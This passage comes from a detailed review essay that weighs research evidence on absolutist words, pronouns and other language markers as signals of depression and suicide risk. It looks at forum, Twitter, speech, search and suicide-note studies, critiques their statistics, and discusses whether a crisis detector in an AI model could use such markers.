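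Du and Sun conclude that absolutist words are significant features for detecting psychological states. The groups differ in their average use of these words, but the classification results suggest that a program that already uses pronouns and sentiment gains almost nothing from adding them. Even the better results probably overstate how well the method works, because the algorithms were trained and tested on posts from the same forums and could learn the topics people usually discuss there.

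### Phrases typical of distorted thinking

In 2021, researchers at Indiana University looked for whole phrases instead of single words, and used Twitter instead of forums. With the help of outside experts in cognitive behavioural therapy, they drew up a list of 241 phrases of one to five words, each meant to express at least one of 12 types of distorted thinking. A phrase went on the list only if the panel agreed unanimously.

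The researchers then searched for people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression. Three team members read these tweets to remove jokes, quotations and remarks about other people. This left 1,035 users with about 1.5 million tweets. The comparison group was 7,349 randomly chosen users with about 6.8 million tweets. The researchers discarded every tweet that contained a word beginning with "diagnos" or "depress", so that the depressed users would not stand out just for mentioning their condition.

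On average, 23.2% of a depressed user's tweets contained at least one of the phrases, compared with 17.3% for a random user. This difference (d = 0.56) is about the same as the recalculated figure for the forums. When the researchers pooled all the tweets in each group, which gives more weight to people who tweet a lot, the phrases were only 13% more common among the depressed users.

The results varied a great deal by type. A ratio of 1 means that the phrases were equally common in both groups:

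| Type of distortion | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalizing | 2.08 | 1.94–2.24 |
| Emotional reasoning | 1.98 | 1.76–2.23 |
| Overgeneralizing | 1.44 | 1.37–1.52 |
| Mental filtering | 1.30 | 1.13–1.47 |
| Disqualifying the positive | 1.23 | 1.14–1.32 |
| Labelling | 1.21 | 1.16–1.26 |
| Dichotomous reasoning | 1.13 | 1.10–1.16 |
| Fortune-telling | 1.11 | 0.96–1.22 |
| Magnification and minimization | 1.08 | 1.04–1.13 |
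| "Should" statements | 1.06 | 1.01–1.10 |
| Mindreading | 1.05 | 0.98–1.12 |
| Catastrophizing | 0.92 | 0.76–1.08 |

Dichotomous reasoning, or all-or-nothing thinking, ranks seventh. Depressed users were only 13% more likely than others to use phrases expressing it in a tweet. They were about twice as likely to use phrases for personalizing (assuming that other people behave badly because of oneself) and for emotional reasoning (treating a feeling as evidence that something is true). If the list measures what it should, all-or-nothing thinking is one of the less distinctive features of depressed people's writing.

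The groups barely differed in how often they used the phrases for "should" statements, which is another poor result for Ellis's theory. But the list had only five phrases, so it may just be a poor measure of such statements.

The phrases probably don't measure distorted thinking very well. Many are ordinary fragments of English. "I am a" is on the list because it can begin a harsh label, such as "I am a failure", but it also begins "I am a nurse". "Nobody" and "everybody" count as dichotomous reasoning wherever they appear. When the researchers tested the 241 phrases one by one, only 73 were significantly more common among depressed users. The proportion was higher for the dichotomous phrases, at 14 out of 23.

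The largest ratios may partly reflect depressed people's greater use of "I" and "my" rather than distorted thinking. Two of the phrases with the highest ratios were "because I feel" and "because my". To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis without phrases containing first-person pronouns. The ratio for emotional reasoning fell slightly, to 1.82, and the ratio for dichotomous reasoning stayed the same. The researchers couldn't check personalizing this way because every phrase of that type contains a first-person pronoun.

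The score is also the share of tweets that match a phrase, with no adjustment for length, so someone who writes longer tweets has more chances to match regardless of what they are thinking. The two groups differed in more than depression. For example, the random users had to have listed a location on their profile, and the depressed users were willing to announce a psychiatric diagnosis in public. The researchers could not verify the diagnoses or exclude depressed people from the random group, although they argue that such errors would make the difference look smaller than it is.

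They say it would be wrong to use the list to diagnose depression from phrases like "literally the worst", because people also write them without thinking in a distorted way.

### When everyone answers the same questions

People choose what to write about on forums and Twitter. A small study in Al-Mosaiwi's thesis removed this choice, and the difference in absolutist word use disappeared.

A research clinic had given 206 young people aged 12 to 18 a set of 20 ambiguous situations and asked them to write how they imagined each one turning out. Some had symptoms of anxiety or depression as severe as those of patients in treatment. Al-Mosaiwi predicted that these participants would use more absolutist words than the rest, but absolutist words made up 0.815% of their writing, compared with 0.831% for the others (p = 0.94).

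First-person and other pronouns combined didn't differ either, at 19.6% and 19.4%. But negative emotion words made up 5.6% of the words written by the more distressed participants and 4.0% of those written by the others. So the content of the answers reflected how the young people were feeling, but their use of "always" and "never" didn't.

This result is tentative. Al-Mosaiwi pooled all the answers to each situation, which left him with 20 documents per group instead of 206 individuals. He then compared the two sets of documents as if they were unrelated, although each pair came from the same situation, which makes a real difference harder to detect. His figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.43 to 0.39 points. A gap as large as the one in the forums (0.48 points) falls just outside that range, but a gap half as large would be well within it. The clinic also hadn't formally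 diagnosed the participants, and adolescents may differ from the adults who presumably wrote most of the forum posts.

Al-Mosaiwi suggests that the effect appears only in natural language and not when people have to address a specific question. That may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the forum effect came largely from what people on depression forums choose to write about. Under either explanation, the effect may not appear in much of what people type to an AI assistant, because many of those messages are requests about a specific task.

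### First-person pronouns as a comparison

Researchers have studied "I", "me" and "my" as markers of depression for much longer than absolutist words. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman, which found that depressed people use more first-person singular pronouns. The link was fairly weak, but it was about equally strong in men and women, in clinical and non-clinical samples, and in speech and writing. There seems to be no comparable meta-analysis of absolutist words, so it is less certain how far their link with depression extends beyond the few settings researchers have studied.

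Newer studies of pronouns mostly agree with the meta-analysis. *Behavioral Activation and Depression Symptomatology* reports that less depressed clients of a text-based therapy service used fewer "I" pronouns and more "we" pronouns in their chats. *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents*, however, reports that healthy controls used more first-person singular pronouns than depressed patients in diagnostic interviews, even after adjusting for how much each person said. The interview questions may have shaped the answers, as the set situations may have in Al-Mosaiwi's study.

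*Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression* tested 67 categories of words in speech that smartphones picked up during daily life. After correction for the number of tests, only words about death were significantly related to depression scores. Even negative emotion words showed almost no relationship. The phones recorded people nearby as well as their owners, which would have blurred any pattern.

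Pronouns may also be better than absolutist words at separating depression from anxiety. For *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 486 people, with varying levels of both conditions, about recent changes and difficulties in their lives. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where most of the team worked, "I" and "my" were relatively specific to depression, while "no" and "not" were relatively specific to anxiety. This is another reason not to treat word lists as interchangeable, because LIWC-22's all-or-none category includes "no", so a high score on it might point towards anxiety, while a high count of "I" would point towards depression.

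Whether absolutist words or first-person singular pronouns are the stronger marker depends on the comparison. In the original forum study, absolutist words separated depression forums from controls better than the pronouns did, with forum-level effect sizes of 3.14 and 1.95. In Du and Sun's post-by-post figures, the pronouns did better, with a d of about 0.9, more than twice that for absolutist words. The choice of controls probably explains much of this difference. People on asthma and cancer forums write about themselves, as people on depression forums do, while people on general forums often write about something else. Du and Sun left out the illness forums, so their pronoun gap partly reflects how much each group wrote about their own lives.

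Content words had larger effects than both in the forum study. For depression, the forum-level effect size was 5.18 for sadness words and 4.36 for negative emotion words. The absolutist index was never the best marker of depression alone in Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's data. They still prefer it because it was also higher in the suicidal-ideation forums than in the others, while the sadness and negative emotion categories were not.

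### Do forum members just write about their illness?

People choose to join depression forums and write there about being depressed, so a difference in their language may come from the topic rather than the person. The forum study shows how strong this effect can be. Words from LIWC's anxiety category, which people would be expected to use on a forum about anxiety, separated anxiety forums from controls with a forum-level effect size of 10, three times the figure for absolutist words.

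Differences in topic can also affect comparisons of Reddit users' posting histories, even though these cover every subject a person has written about. In *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025) analysed the histories of 312 users who had disclosed a diagnosis of depression and 2,795 who had not. The organisers of eRisk, a competition for detecting mental health problems early, had already removed the posts that disclosed the diagnosis. "I" and "me" still made up 4.81% of the depressed users' words, compared with 2.50% for the others. But words such as "depression" and "meds" were also typical of the depressed group, while "wallet" and "cryptocurrency" were typical of the controls. Some of the gap may therefore come from topic, since people have more reason to write "I" when discussing their medication than when discussing cryptocurrency.

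Kara and colleagues built a detector that combined a language model with the vocabulary typical of depressed users, though they didn't test absolutist words. The detector identified 97% of the depressed users it assessed, but about five of every six people it flagged were not in the depressed group.

Absolutist words are less prone to this problem than "meds" because they don't belong to any one subject. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone also found that people on asthma, diabetes and cancer forums, who write about being ill too, scored no higher on their index than people on general forums. Writing about an illness is therefore not enough to raise the index, which answers the simplest version of the objection.

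This doesn't settle the matter, because people may write about depression differently than about asthma. Someone who starts a thread about an inhaler often has a practical question, while someone who starts one on a depression forum may be trying to describe their whole life, which is difficult without words like "everything" and "always". Collecting only first posts could make this problem worse, since people tend to start a thread when they want help, perhaps at a particularly bad moment. Their replies, in which they encourage someone else or chat about their week, might have looked more like ordinary writing.

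Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone didn't know whether anyone on a depression forum had a diagnosis, or how many people on the control forums were depressed. Depressed people in the control group would have made the gap look too small. But the depression forum users were also self-selected. People who seek out a forum and write at least 100 words about their depression may be unusually ill or unusually articulate, and many depressed people would never do it.

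The best answer to both problems is evidence from people who were not writing on an illness forum. Among them, the difference usually remains but tends to be smaller. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, found that absolutist words made up 2.12% of the speech of German adults whom interviewers had diagnosed with depression, and 1.60% for people who had never been depressed. Everyone answered the same questions, although the questions were about their mood. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied people who donated their ChatGPT histories. They compared those with at least moderate depressive symptoms to the rest and found a d of only 0.22 for absolutist words and 0.29 for first-person pronouns.

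Absolutist words were about 50% more common on depression forums than on control forums, 33% more common in the German speech and 18% more common in the ChatGPT histories. The measures and samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the order makes sense if part of the forum effect comes from the setting. If so, a company that used forum posts to choose its threshold would expect a larger difference than its own users are likely to show.

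## Suicidal thinking and suicidal behaviour

A crisis detector has to find suicidal people and distinguish them from people who are depressed but not suicidal. Clinicians looked for all-or-nothing thinking in suicidal patients decades before researchers counted words in forum posts, and the clinicians' results were mixed.

### Extreme ratings and stories about pictures

Much of the early work used the semantic differential, a questionnaire from the 1950s in which people rate a concept such as "life" on several scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad. Researchers treated a tendency to choose the ends of the scales as a sign of dichotomous thinking.

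The American psychologist Charles Neuringer used rating scales to test whether suicidal patients think more dichotomously than other people. They gave more extreme ratings than normal subjects, but so did patients with psychosomatic illnesses. He concluded that dichotomous thinking was common among emotionally disturbed people in general, not just suicidal ones.

Later comparisons with other patients were also discouraging. In *The Semantic Differential as an Indicator of Suicidal Behavior and Tendencies*, Blau, Farberow and Grayson examined data from 313 neuropsychiatric patients and judged the questionnaire inadequate for telling suicidal from nonsuicidal behaviour. In *Field Dependence and Dichotomous Thinking in Patients who Have Attempted Suicide*, Schmidtke found no difference in dichotomous thinking between people who had attempted suicide and psychiatric controls.

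Neuringer did find a difference among suicidal women. In *The Thinking Processes in Suicidal Women*, he reports that those with high lethality, whose suicidal behaviour was the most likely to end in death, were more likely to think dichotomously. In *Relationship Between Life and Death Among Individuals of Varying Levels of Suicidality*, he compared how women at three levels of lethality rated life and death, and found that the highest group rated life negatively and death positively.

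That result depends on the direction of the ratings as well as how extreme they are. Someone who rates life as extremely good and death as extremely bad gives ratings as extreme as someone who does the opposite, but only the second person's ratings are cause for alarm. The absolutist index also ignores direction.

Litinsky and Haslam, in *Dichotomous thinking as a sign of suicide risk on the TAT*, used stories instead of ratings. They compared suicidal and nonsuicidal patients on the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which asks people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures. They thought the concept of dichotomous thinking was too vague, so they wrote a scheme for coding several forms of it. The suicidal patients scored higher only on a narrow form, in which a story contains two diametrically opposed possibilities. The groups did not differ on weaker forms, in which the alternatives were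 compatible or there were more than two.

A word count would probably miss this distinction. An invented example of the narrow form is "Either she takes him back or he's finished", and a weaker one is "he might write to her, or go and stay with his brother". Neither contains any of the 19 absolutist words, so both have an index of zero.

The suicidal patients also told shorter stories, which Litinsky and Haslam link to other evidence that such patients tend to be mentally and emotionally "shut down". If suicidal users also type less, an assistant will have less text to score when assessing them.

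A theory of suicide links this style of thinking to particular words. *Genuine and simulated suicide notes* (Ioannou and Debowska, 2014) describes a state called constriction, a kind of tunnel vision in which a person can think only in either-or terms and sees suicide as the only solution. According to the paper, constriction shows in words such as "only", "always", "never" and "either/or". The absolutist dictionary includes "always" and "never" but not "only" or "either", although "either" is closer to what Litinsky and Haslam found.

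### The suicidal-ideation forums

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone counted the words directly. Their suicidal-ideation group consisted of 368 members of four English-language forums. Its mean index was 1.80%, compared with 1.45% on the depression forums and 0.97% on the control forums. The members' scores had a standard deviation of 1.04, which gives these effect sizes for individuals:

d against controls = (1.80 − 0.97) / √((1.04² + 0.85²) / 2) = 0.87

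d against depression = (1.80 − 1.45) / √((1.04² + 1.00²) / 2) = 0.34

If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.73 against controls but only 0.60 against members of depression forums. A single threshold shows what this means in practice. If a gate flagged everyone with an index above about 1.7%, it would flag roughly these shares of each group:

| Forums | Members flagged |
|---|---|
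| Control | 20% |
| Anxiety | 40% |
| Depression | 41% |
| Suicidal ideation | 54% |

The gate would miss nearly half of the suicidal group while flagging two in five of the anxious and depressed members. Raising the threshold to about 2.7% would reduce false alarms to 10% of the depression forum members, but the gate would then miss about four in five members of the suicidal-ideation forums.

The published effect sizes of 4.56 against controls and 1.71 against depression are much larger because, as before, they describe differences between forums.

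Because one unusual community among only four forums could have produced the result, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone repeated the comparison leaving out each suicidal-ideation forum in turn. The group still scored significantly higher than the control, anxiety and depression groups each time. They also cite an earlier study of four forums, one each for suicide, depression, anxiety and journalism, which found differences in dichotomous expressions. The pattern is therefore probably real for English-language forums of this kind, although studies in other languages have not found the same difference between suicidal and depressed people.

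### Words about death

The same paper contains a much better marker of suicidal forums. LIWC has a category for words about death, and Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone ran it for comparison. The forum-level effect sizes still allow a fair comparison of the two word lists:

| Suicidal-ideation forums compared with | Absolutist words | Death words |
|---|---|---|
| Control forums | 4.56 | 8.08 |
| Anxiety forums | 1.74 | 5.70 |
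| Depression forums | 1.71 | 5.28 |

Death words have the biggest advantage in distinguishing suicidal people from anxious or depressed people, which is where triage most needs help. They were also more common on the depression forums than on the control forums (d = 2.42).

People on a suicide forum write about death because that is what the forum is for, so the death-word result is partly circular, as was the result for anxiety words. A count of death words would also flag harmless messages in an assistant, where users ask about dead batteries and how to kill a frozen program.

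But crisis detectors are already designed to flag people who write that they want to die. Absolutist words would be more useful if they revealed suicidal thoughts in people who avoid the subject, whereas the members of these forums were discussing such thoughts openly.

### Away from suicide forums

Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, come closer to testing this. They studied 992 Reddit users who said they had borderline personality disorder. Raters recorded when these users disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or self-injury without suicidal intent. The researchers removed the 1,968 posts in which raters had found such disclosures and measured the language of the rest. Absolutist words, measured by LIWC-22's category, were slightly more common among users who had more often disclosed recent suicidality.

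The correlation was 0.11, so differences in absolutist language accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how users ranked on disclosures. Several other categories did as well or a little better:

| Word category | Recent suicidality | Recent self-injury |
|---|---|---|
| "I" words | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Negative emotion | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Anger | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sadness | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Swear words | 0.11 | 0.03 |
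| Absolutist words | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The most interesting result for the theory is in the last column, where absolutist words were associated only with suicidality, while "I" words and negative emotion words were associated with both suicidality and self-injury. Entwistle and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern for all-or-nothing thinking. This is some support for a link specific to suicidality, but the link is very weak, and the large majority of the recent disclosures concerned suicidal thoughts and feelings rather than attempts.

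*Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* compared short recordings, averaging 71 words, by veterans with and without suicidal thoughts. Superlative adverbs were slightly more common in those by veterans with suicidal thoughts, but no language feature remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Superlatives such as "most" are also extreme rather than absolute, in Al-Mosaiwi's terms.

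*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* takes on the harder task of separating suicidal thoughts from depression. Verbs, prepositions and past-tense markers stood out in answers to a question about suicide. The researchers suggest that the past tense may reflect rumination or accounts of earlier attempts, and that prepositions may reflect concrete plans, which involve times and places. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. An interviewer who has already asked about suicide can also learn more from the content of the answer than from the number of prepositions in it.

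### Google searches and suicide rates

In *Absolutist Words From Search Volume Data Predict State-Level Suicide Rates*, Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski (2020) make the boldest claim about absolutist words and actual deaths. They used Google Trends, which shows how often people in a region search for a word relative to all other searches. For each of the 50 US states and each year from 2004 to 2017, they added up the figures for the 19 absolutist words and compared the total with the state's suicide rate.

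Suicide rates were higher when the search index was higher (β = 0.22, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.31). This estimate accounts for a steady national trend and differences between states, and it hardly changed when Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski adjusted for economic output per person and gun ownership. The index also predicted the following year's suicide rate (β = 0.16).

They wrongly interpret the 0.22 as meaning that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index goes with 22% more suicides. If the suicide rates were standardised too, a β of 0.22 means a rise of 0.22 standard deviations in the suicide rate. For states that average 14 suicides per 100,000 people with a standard deviation of 4, that would be 0.88 more suicides per 100,000, or about 6%. If only the search index was standardised, the same β would mean 0.22 more suicides per 100,000, which is less than 2%.

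The evidence about timing is also weak. The model that predicts next year's suicide rate from this year's searches leaves out this year's suicide rate, which would probably be a far better predictor. Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski favour the view that absolutist thinking leads to suicides, partly because the model for that direction scored better on AIC, a measure of fit. But AIC can compare only models of the same outcome, and one of their models predicts suicides while the other predicts searches.

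In the reverse direction, more suicides in one year were associated with a slightly lower search index the next year (β = −0.09). The paper suggests this may be because suicide reduces the number of depressed people in the population. But at around 14 deaths per 100,000 people, the effect on a state's searches would be far too small to notice.

It is also unclear what the index measures. It counts every search that contains one of the words, so searches for a "full movie" or Whole Foods raise it. Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski argue that the context doesn't matter because absolutist language is a sign of depression in itself. They support this partly with research on the "writings of suicidal individuals", but the study they cite for it is about the poetry of one person, Anne Sexton.

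Even a perfect correlation between places would not show that the people who use absolutist words are the ones at risk. Imagine two states with 1,000 people each. In one, 200 people use a lot of absolutist words and 10 people are suicidal. In the other, 300 people use a lot of them and 20 are suicidal. The state with more absolutist language has more suicidal people, but the individuals could be distributed like this:

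| | Suicidal among heavy users of absolutist words | Suicidal among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Second state | 6 of 300 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |

Within each state, a person's choice of words would be unrelated to their risk. A recession or another misfortune in the second state might have raised both figures. Comparisons between two years in one state have the same problem. An assistant that scored its users based on this study would be committing the ecological fallacy, which is mistaking a pattern between groups for a pattern between individuals.

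Adam-Troian, Bonetto and Arciszewski (2022), in *Using absolutist word frequency from online searches to measure population mental health*, tested the search index against surveys of depression and anxiety during the pandemic, not against suicides. Across 20 weekly data points in the UK, the index correlated at 0.83 with depression and 0.68 with anxiety, according to their results section, but their abstract gives 0.68 as the figure for depression.

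All three measures fell over those 20 weeks, so they would have correlated even if they were unrelated. When Adam-Troian and colleagues removed the downward trends, the correlation with depression dropped to 0.61 and the correlation with anxiety became negative, at −0.50. The French data were better, with 16 survey waves in 12 regions, and again showed a link with depression (β = 0.23) but no clear link with anxiety. The index may therefore reflect a country's mood, which could be useful to a health ministry, but it doesn't help an assistant identify which users may be at risk.

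### Suicide notes

Suicide notes are the most direct evidence of how people write shortly before they die. *Suicide in Italy*, a review of suicide from a forensic perspective, states that many notes express black-and-white thinking through words like "always" and "never". Other emotional letters may contain these words just as often, so their presence in suicide notes doesn't make them a marker. For example, "I will always love you" would be natural in either a suicide note or a birthday card.

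How much suicide notes differ from other writing depends on what they are compared with. In a 1959 paper, Osgood and Walker compared suicide notes with ordinary letters to relatives and with fake notes by people who were not suicidal. Many of their measures separated the real notes from the ordinary letters, but fewer separated them from the fakes. People who are not suicidal can evidently produce some of the language of suicide notes when they imagine writing one.

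In *Paradoxical positivity*, Leavitt, Hong and Walker compared notes by 38 people who had died by suicide in two southern US cities with 38 blogs on each of three topics: depression, suicidal thoughts and food. Troublingly for a crisis detector, the notes contained fewer markers of distress than the blogs about depression and suicidal thoughts, and more positive emotion words than any of the three groups of blogs.

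Leavitt and colleagues suggest that deciding to die may reduce distress, which would fit the calm message about the cat. However, they report differences in pronouns and in words about emotion, religion and death, not in absolutist words. The notes and blogs were also written by different people for different readers. Someone saying goodbye to their family may try to comfort them, regardless of their own feelings. Many people who die by suicide leave no note.

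### Crisis chats, attempts and deaths

Researchers who work with crisis services have mostly built their word lists around what suicidal people talk about. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for online counselling, uses a list of over 4,000 phrases in 20 categories. The categories draw on established questionnaires about symptoms of depression, feeling like a burden to others, and suicidal behaviour. The list in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, a study of real-time crisis chats, draws on similar sources and also covers feeling that one does not belong and the agitation that can come shortly before an attempt.

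Lists that include phrases about being a burden may work better than counts of absolutist words. In "They'd all be better off without me", a count of absolutist words would pick up only "all", the least worrying part of the sentence, while a list that includes burden phrases could pick up "better off without me".

Claims about absolutist words have nevertheless spread into research on counselling. *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities*, a study of counselling by text, says there is some evidence that absolutist words "may predict suicidal ideation better than negative emotion words" or first-person pronouns. "Predict" overstates the forum study's result, because that study did not follow anyone over time.

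None of the studies described here used a person's absolutist words to predict a later suicide attempt or death by suicide. The closest evidence on attempts concerns emotional language. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, a review of research with smartphones and other sensors, reports that increases in angry language and decreases in positive language could distinguish suicide attempts from lower-risk states, but that self-focused language did not reliably do so.

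Health records are a poor way to fill the gap, even though researchers can link them to later attempts and deaths. Clinicians write most of the text in them, so an "always" or "never" usually reflects the clinician's wording. For example, "has never attempted suicide" would count as absolutist although it is reassuring.

A proper test would need people's own messages from before a suicide attempt or death, along with messages from similar people who came to no harm. This would be difficult for deaths because they are rare. At a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow about 700,000 people for a year to expect 100 deaths. Attempts are much more common, so studying them would be more practical. Such a study could also check whether absolutist words improve prediction beyond asking people if they are thinking about suicide.

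## Whether the words rise when a person gets worse

The forum studies compared different people. An assistant that talks to the same user for months could also compare that user's new messages with their usual writing. This would help in a crisis only if absolutist words become more common as a person gets worse.

Some risk factors never change. Someone whose parents both had depression is more likely than average to become depressed, but their family history stays the same however they are feeling. Psychologists call a lasting characteristic a trait and a temporary condition a state. Doctors can use a marker of a trait to decide whom to monitor over the coming years, but a crisis marker has to change with the person's state to show that something is different now.

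Depressed people could use more absolutist words than others without using more of them on their worst days, because a difference between people doesn't guarantee a matching change within each person. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but anyone who types faster than usual will probably make more of them.

Suppose one user's absolutist index is usually 2.2%, while another's is usually 0.8% but rises to 1.6% in a crisis. A gate with a threshold of 1.8% would flag the first user on an ordinary day and miss the second in the crisis. Comparing each user with their own average would solve this, but only if crises raise the index.

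*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change of focus in suicide research, from who is at risk to when they are at risk. Frequent surveys have shown that suicidal thoughts can come and go within a single day.

### Three recordings a day

Bauer and colleagues followed the same people's speech and mood for two weeks. They recruited 144 German-speaking adults in three groups of 48, matched for age, gender and education. One group had a diagnosis of depression, a second, subclinical group had some symptoms but not enough for a diagnosis, and the third had never been depressed.

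A smartphone prompted each person in the morning, at midday and in the late afternoon. They said aloud how they felt, how they were coping with the feeling and how they would like to cope with it. They then rated how depressed they felt on an 11-point scale, said a thought that would improve their mood and repeated it twice. They completed an average of 39 of the 42 prompts, which gave about 5,700 assessments.

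Software transcribed the recordings, and a spreadsheet counted German translations of the 19 absolutist words. Interviewers rated the severity of each person's depression before and after the two weeks, using the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression.

| Group | Hamilton score before | Hamilton score after | Absolutist index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical depression | 14.8 | 15.3 | 2.12% |
| Subclinical symptoms | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.03% |
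| Never depressed | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.60% |

The clinical and never-depressed groups differed significantly on the index, with an implied d of 0.58, close to the figure for individual forum members. The subclinical group didn't differ reliably from either, though its difference from the never-depressed group was close to significant (p = 0.057). Its symptoms were only about a third as severe as the clinical group's, yet its index was almost as high. If the index rose steadily with severity, one would expect a larger gap between these two groups, but groups of 48 are too small to settle the matter.

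Bauer and colleagues then tested how the index related to people's ratings of depressed mood. These are the changes in the rating that went with one extra percentage point of absolutist words:

| Comparison | Change in depressed mood | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, averaged over two weeks | +0.315 | Yes |
| Same person, same moment, negative recording | −0.044 | Yes |
| Same person, same moment, neutral recording | +0.006 | No |
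| Same person, same moment, positive recording | −0.007 | No |
| Same person, one prompt later | +0.002 | No |
| Same person, two prompts later | +0.022 | Yes |
| Same person, three prompts later | +0.014 | Yes |

People who used more absolutist words on average also felt more depressed on average. But people did not reliably use more absolutist words when they felt worse, in any kind of recording. In recordings that a language model had classified as negative, when people used more absolutist words than usual, they felt slightly less depressed at that moment. The paper's abstract reports this result for people with elevated symptoms, but the analysis found it in negative recordings, regardless of who made them.

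All the effects within a person were tiny. In negative recordings, the index would have to rise by about 23 percentage points to correspond to a one-point drop in depressed mood. The later effects were even smaller. Rating depressed mood one point higher predicted a rating 0.24 points higher two prompts later, and the index would have to rise by about 11 percentage points to predict the same increase. Bauer and colleagues suggest that health apps could use the count to offer help at the right moment, but asking people how they feel would be far more informative.

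The index was also very unstable. An unusually high index at one prompt predicted only a slightly higher one at the next (a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.44 for mood). Much of the variation may therefore come from which words someone happened to use in a short recording. This could hide a real connection with mood, but an assistant would have the same problem.

People with a higher average index had more severe depression at the end of the two weeks, by about 1.4 Hamilton points for each percentage point. After Bauer and colleagues adjusted for severity at the start, the index no longer predicted severity at the end (p = 0.56). Severity had barely changed, so there was little change for the index to predict. Bauer and colleagues recommend repeating the test during treatment, when symptoms should change more.

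### Short relief and a later cost

Bauer and colleagues had expected absolutist words to go with worse mood at the same moment. When they found the opposite in negative recordings, they added the analyses of later mood and proposed an explanation for both results. They suggest that sweeping statements may regulate emotion by helping briefly but making things worse later. For example, saying "the whole day was awful" lets someone avoid thinking about the particular remark that hurt them, which eases some pain now but may keep them brooding for longer. Bauer and colleagues cite similar research on memory, in which people recall their past in general terms to avoid painful details and ruminate more as a result.

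The idea is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. Nobody rated their mood before they began speaking, so the study can't show that the words brought any relief. Someone who already felt a little better might have spoken more emphatically. People also recorded the mood-lifting thought last, after they had rated their mood. A person who said "everything will be fine" three times would have added three absolutist words too late to affect the rating.

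The evidence for a later drop in mood has problems too. The effect was absent at the next prompt and appeared only at the two after that. The result for three prompts later (p = 0.048) would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests, although the result for two prompts later (p = 0.001) probably would. But positive recordings also predicted slightly worse mood two prompts later, which the explanation doesn't account for. Perhaps the effect reflected something else, such as the time of day.

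The pattern of early relief followed by worse mood also appeared only for certain words, notably "ganz" ("whole"), which can also mean "quite". "Absolut" ("absolutely") was associated with worse mood both immediately and later. Bauer and colleagues registered their hypotheses after collecting the data and added the analyses of later mood after a surprising result, so their explanation still needs to be tested on new data.

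If the explanation is right, it complicates triage, because the count of absolutist words would rise while the person felt slightly better, and they would feel worse only hours later.

### The weeks around a suicidal episode

Absolutist words might still become more frequent before a suicidal episode, since ordinary changes in mood are not crises. Entwistle and colleagues tested this by following some of their Reddit users with borderline personality disorder over time. They found 159 disclosures of recent suicidality by 124 users, and compared each user's posts from the three weeks before a disclosure with those from the three weeks after.

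The use of absolutist words didn't change significantly over this period, and neither did the use of "I" words. Anxiety words became more common two weeks before the disclosure, and sadness words and swear words became more common in the final week. Users also posted more often as the disclosure approached. Users with more disclosures of suicidality used slightly more absolutist words in general, but their use didn't detectably rise around the episodes, which is consistent with absolutist words being a marker of a trait.

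The test could easily have missed a small rise. Many users posted little, and a week counted even if it had only a single post of 25 words. The analysis also left out the day of the disclosure, when an assistant would most need a signal. It included only users who posted in at least two of the three weeks afterwards, which excluded anyone who died or stopped posting. Because the recent disclosures were mostly about suicidal thoughts, the result is also weak evidence about attempts.

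The increases in other kinds of words are also uncertain. Entwistle and colleagues tested 16 categories without correcting for the number of tests, and some of the patterns are hard to interpret. For instance, the use of swear words fell in the week after the disclosure, rose sharply the next week and then fell again.

They also cite an earlier study by De Choudhury and colleagues as evidence that absolutist language precedes suicidality. That study used posts on mental health forums to predict which users would go on to express suicidal thoughts. *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?* lists greater self-focus and poor interaction with the community among the study's other warning signs. But predicting which users will become suicidal doesn't show that their absolutist words increase beforehand, because people who always write in absolutes could be more likely to become suicidal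 without any change in their language.

Treves and colleagues studied text written much closer to actual emergencies, though from only five people. They collected everything 223 high-risk adolescents typed on their phones for up to six months. Five of them were hospitalized for a suicidal crisis while the researchers had recent text from them, and four of the five had attempted suicide the day before. The five averaged about 21,000 entries each, most only a few words long.

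In four of the five cases, both suicide-related language and negative messages were more common in the last ten days before hospital admission than in the study as a whole. Suicide-related language rose most in the last five days, and for one teenager it was 11 times its usual level on the day before admission. But both measures also rose at times when no admission followed soon after. With five cases and no statistical model, Treves and colleagues could not estimate how many false alarms a warning system would produce.

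The study didn't measure absolutist words, so these cases don't show whether those words also rose. It does show that comparing a person's messages with their own average is feasible. The phones supplied text on 96% of the days before admission, while participants answered mood surveys on only about a third of those days.

Two clinicians who read the messages noticed family arguments and conflicts with friends that the software largely missed. One teenager's crisis seemed connected to a friend's dangerous behaviour, a link the clinicians could see only by reading many messages together. Counting "always" and "never" would be even less likely to reveal it.

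### What remains after recovery

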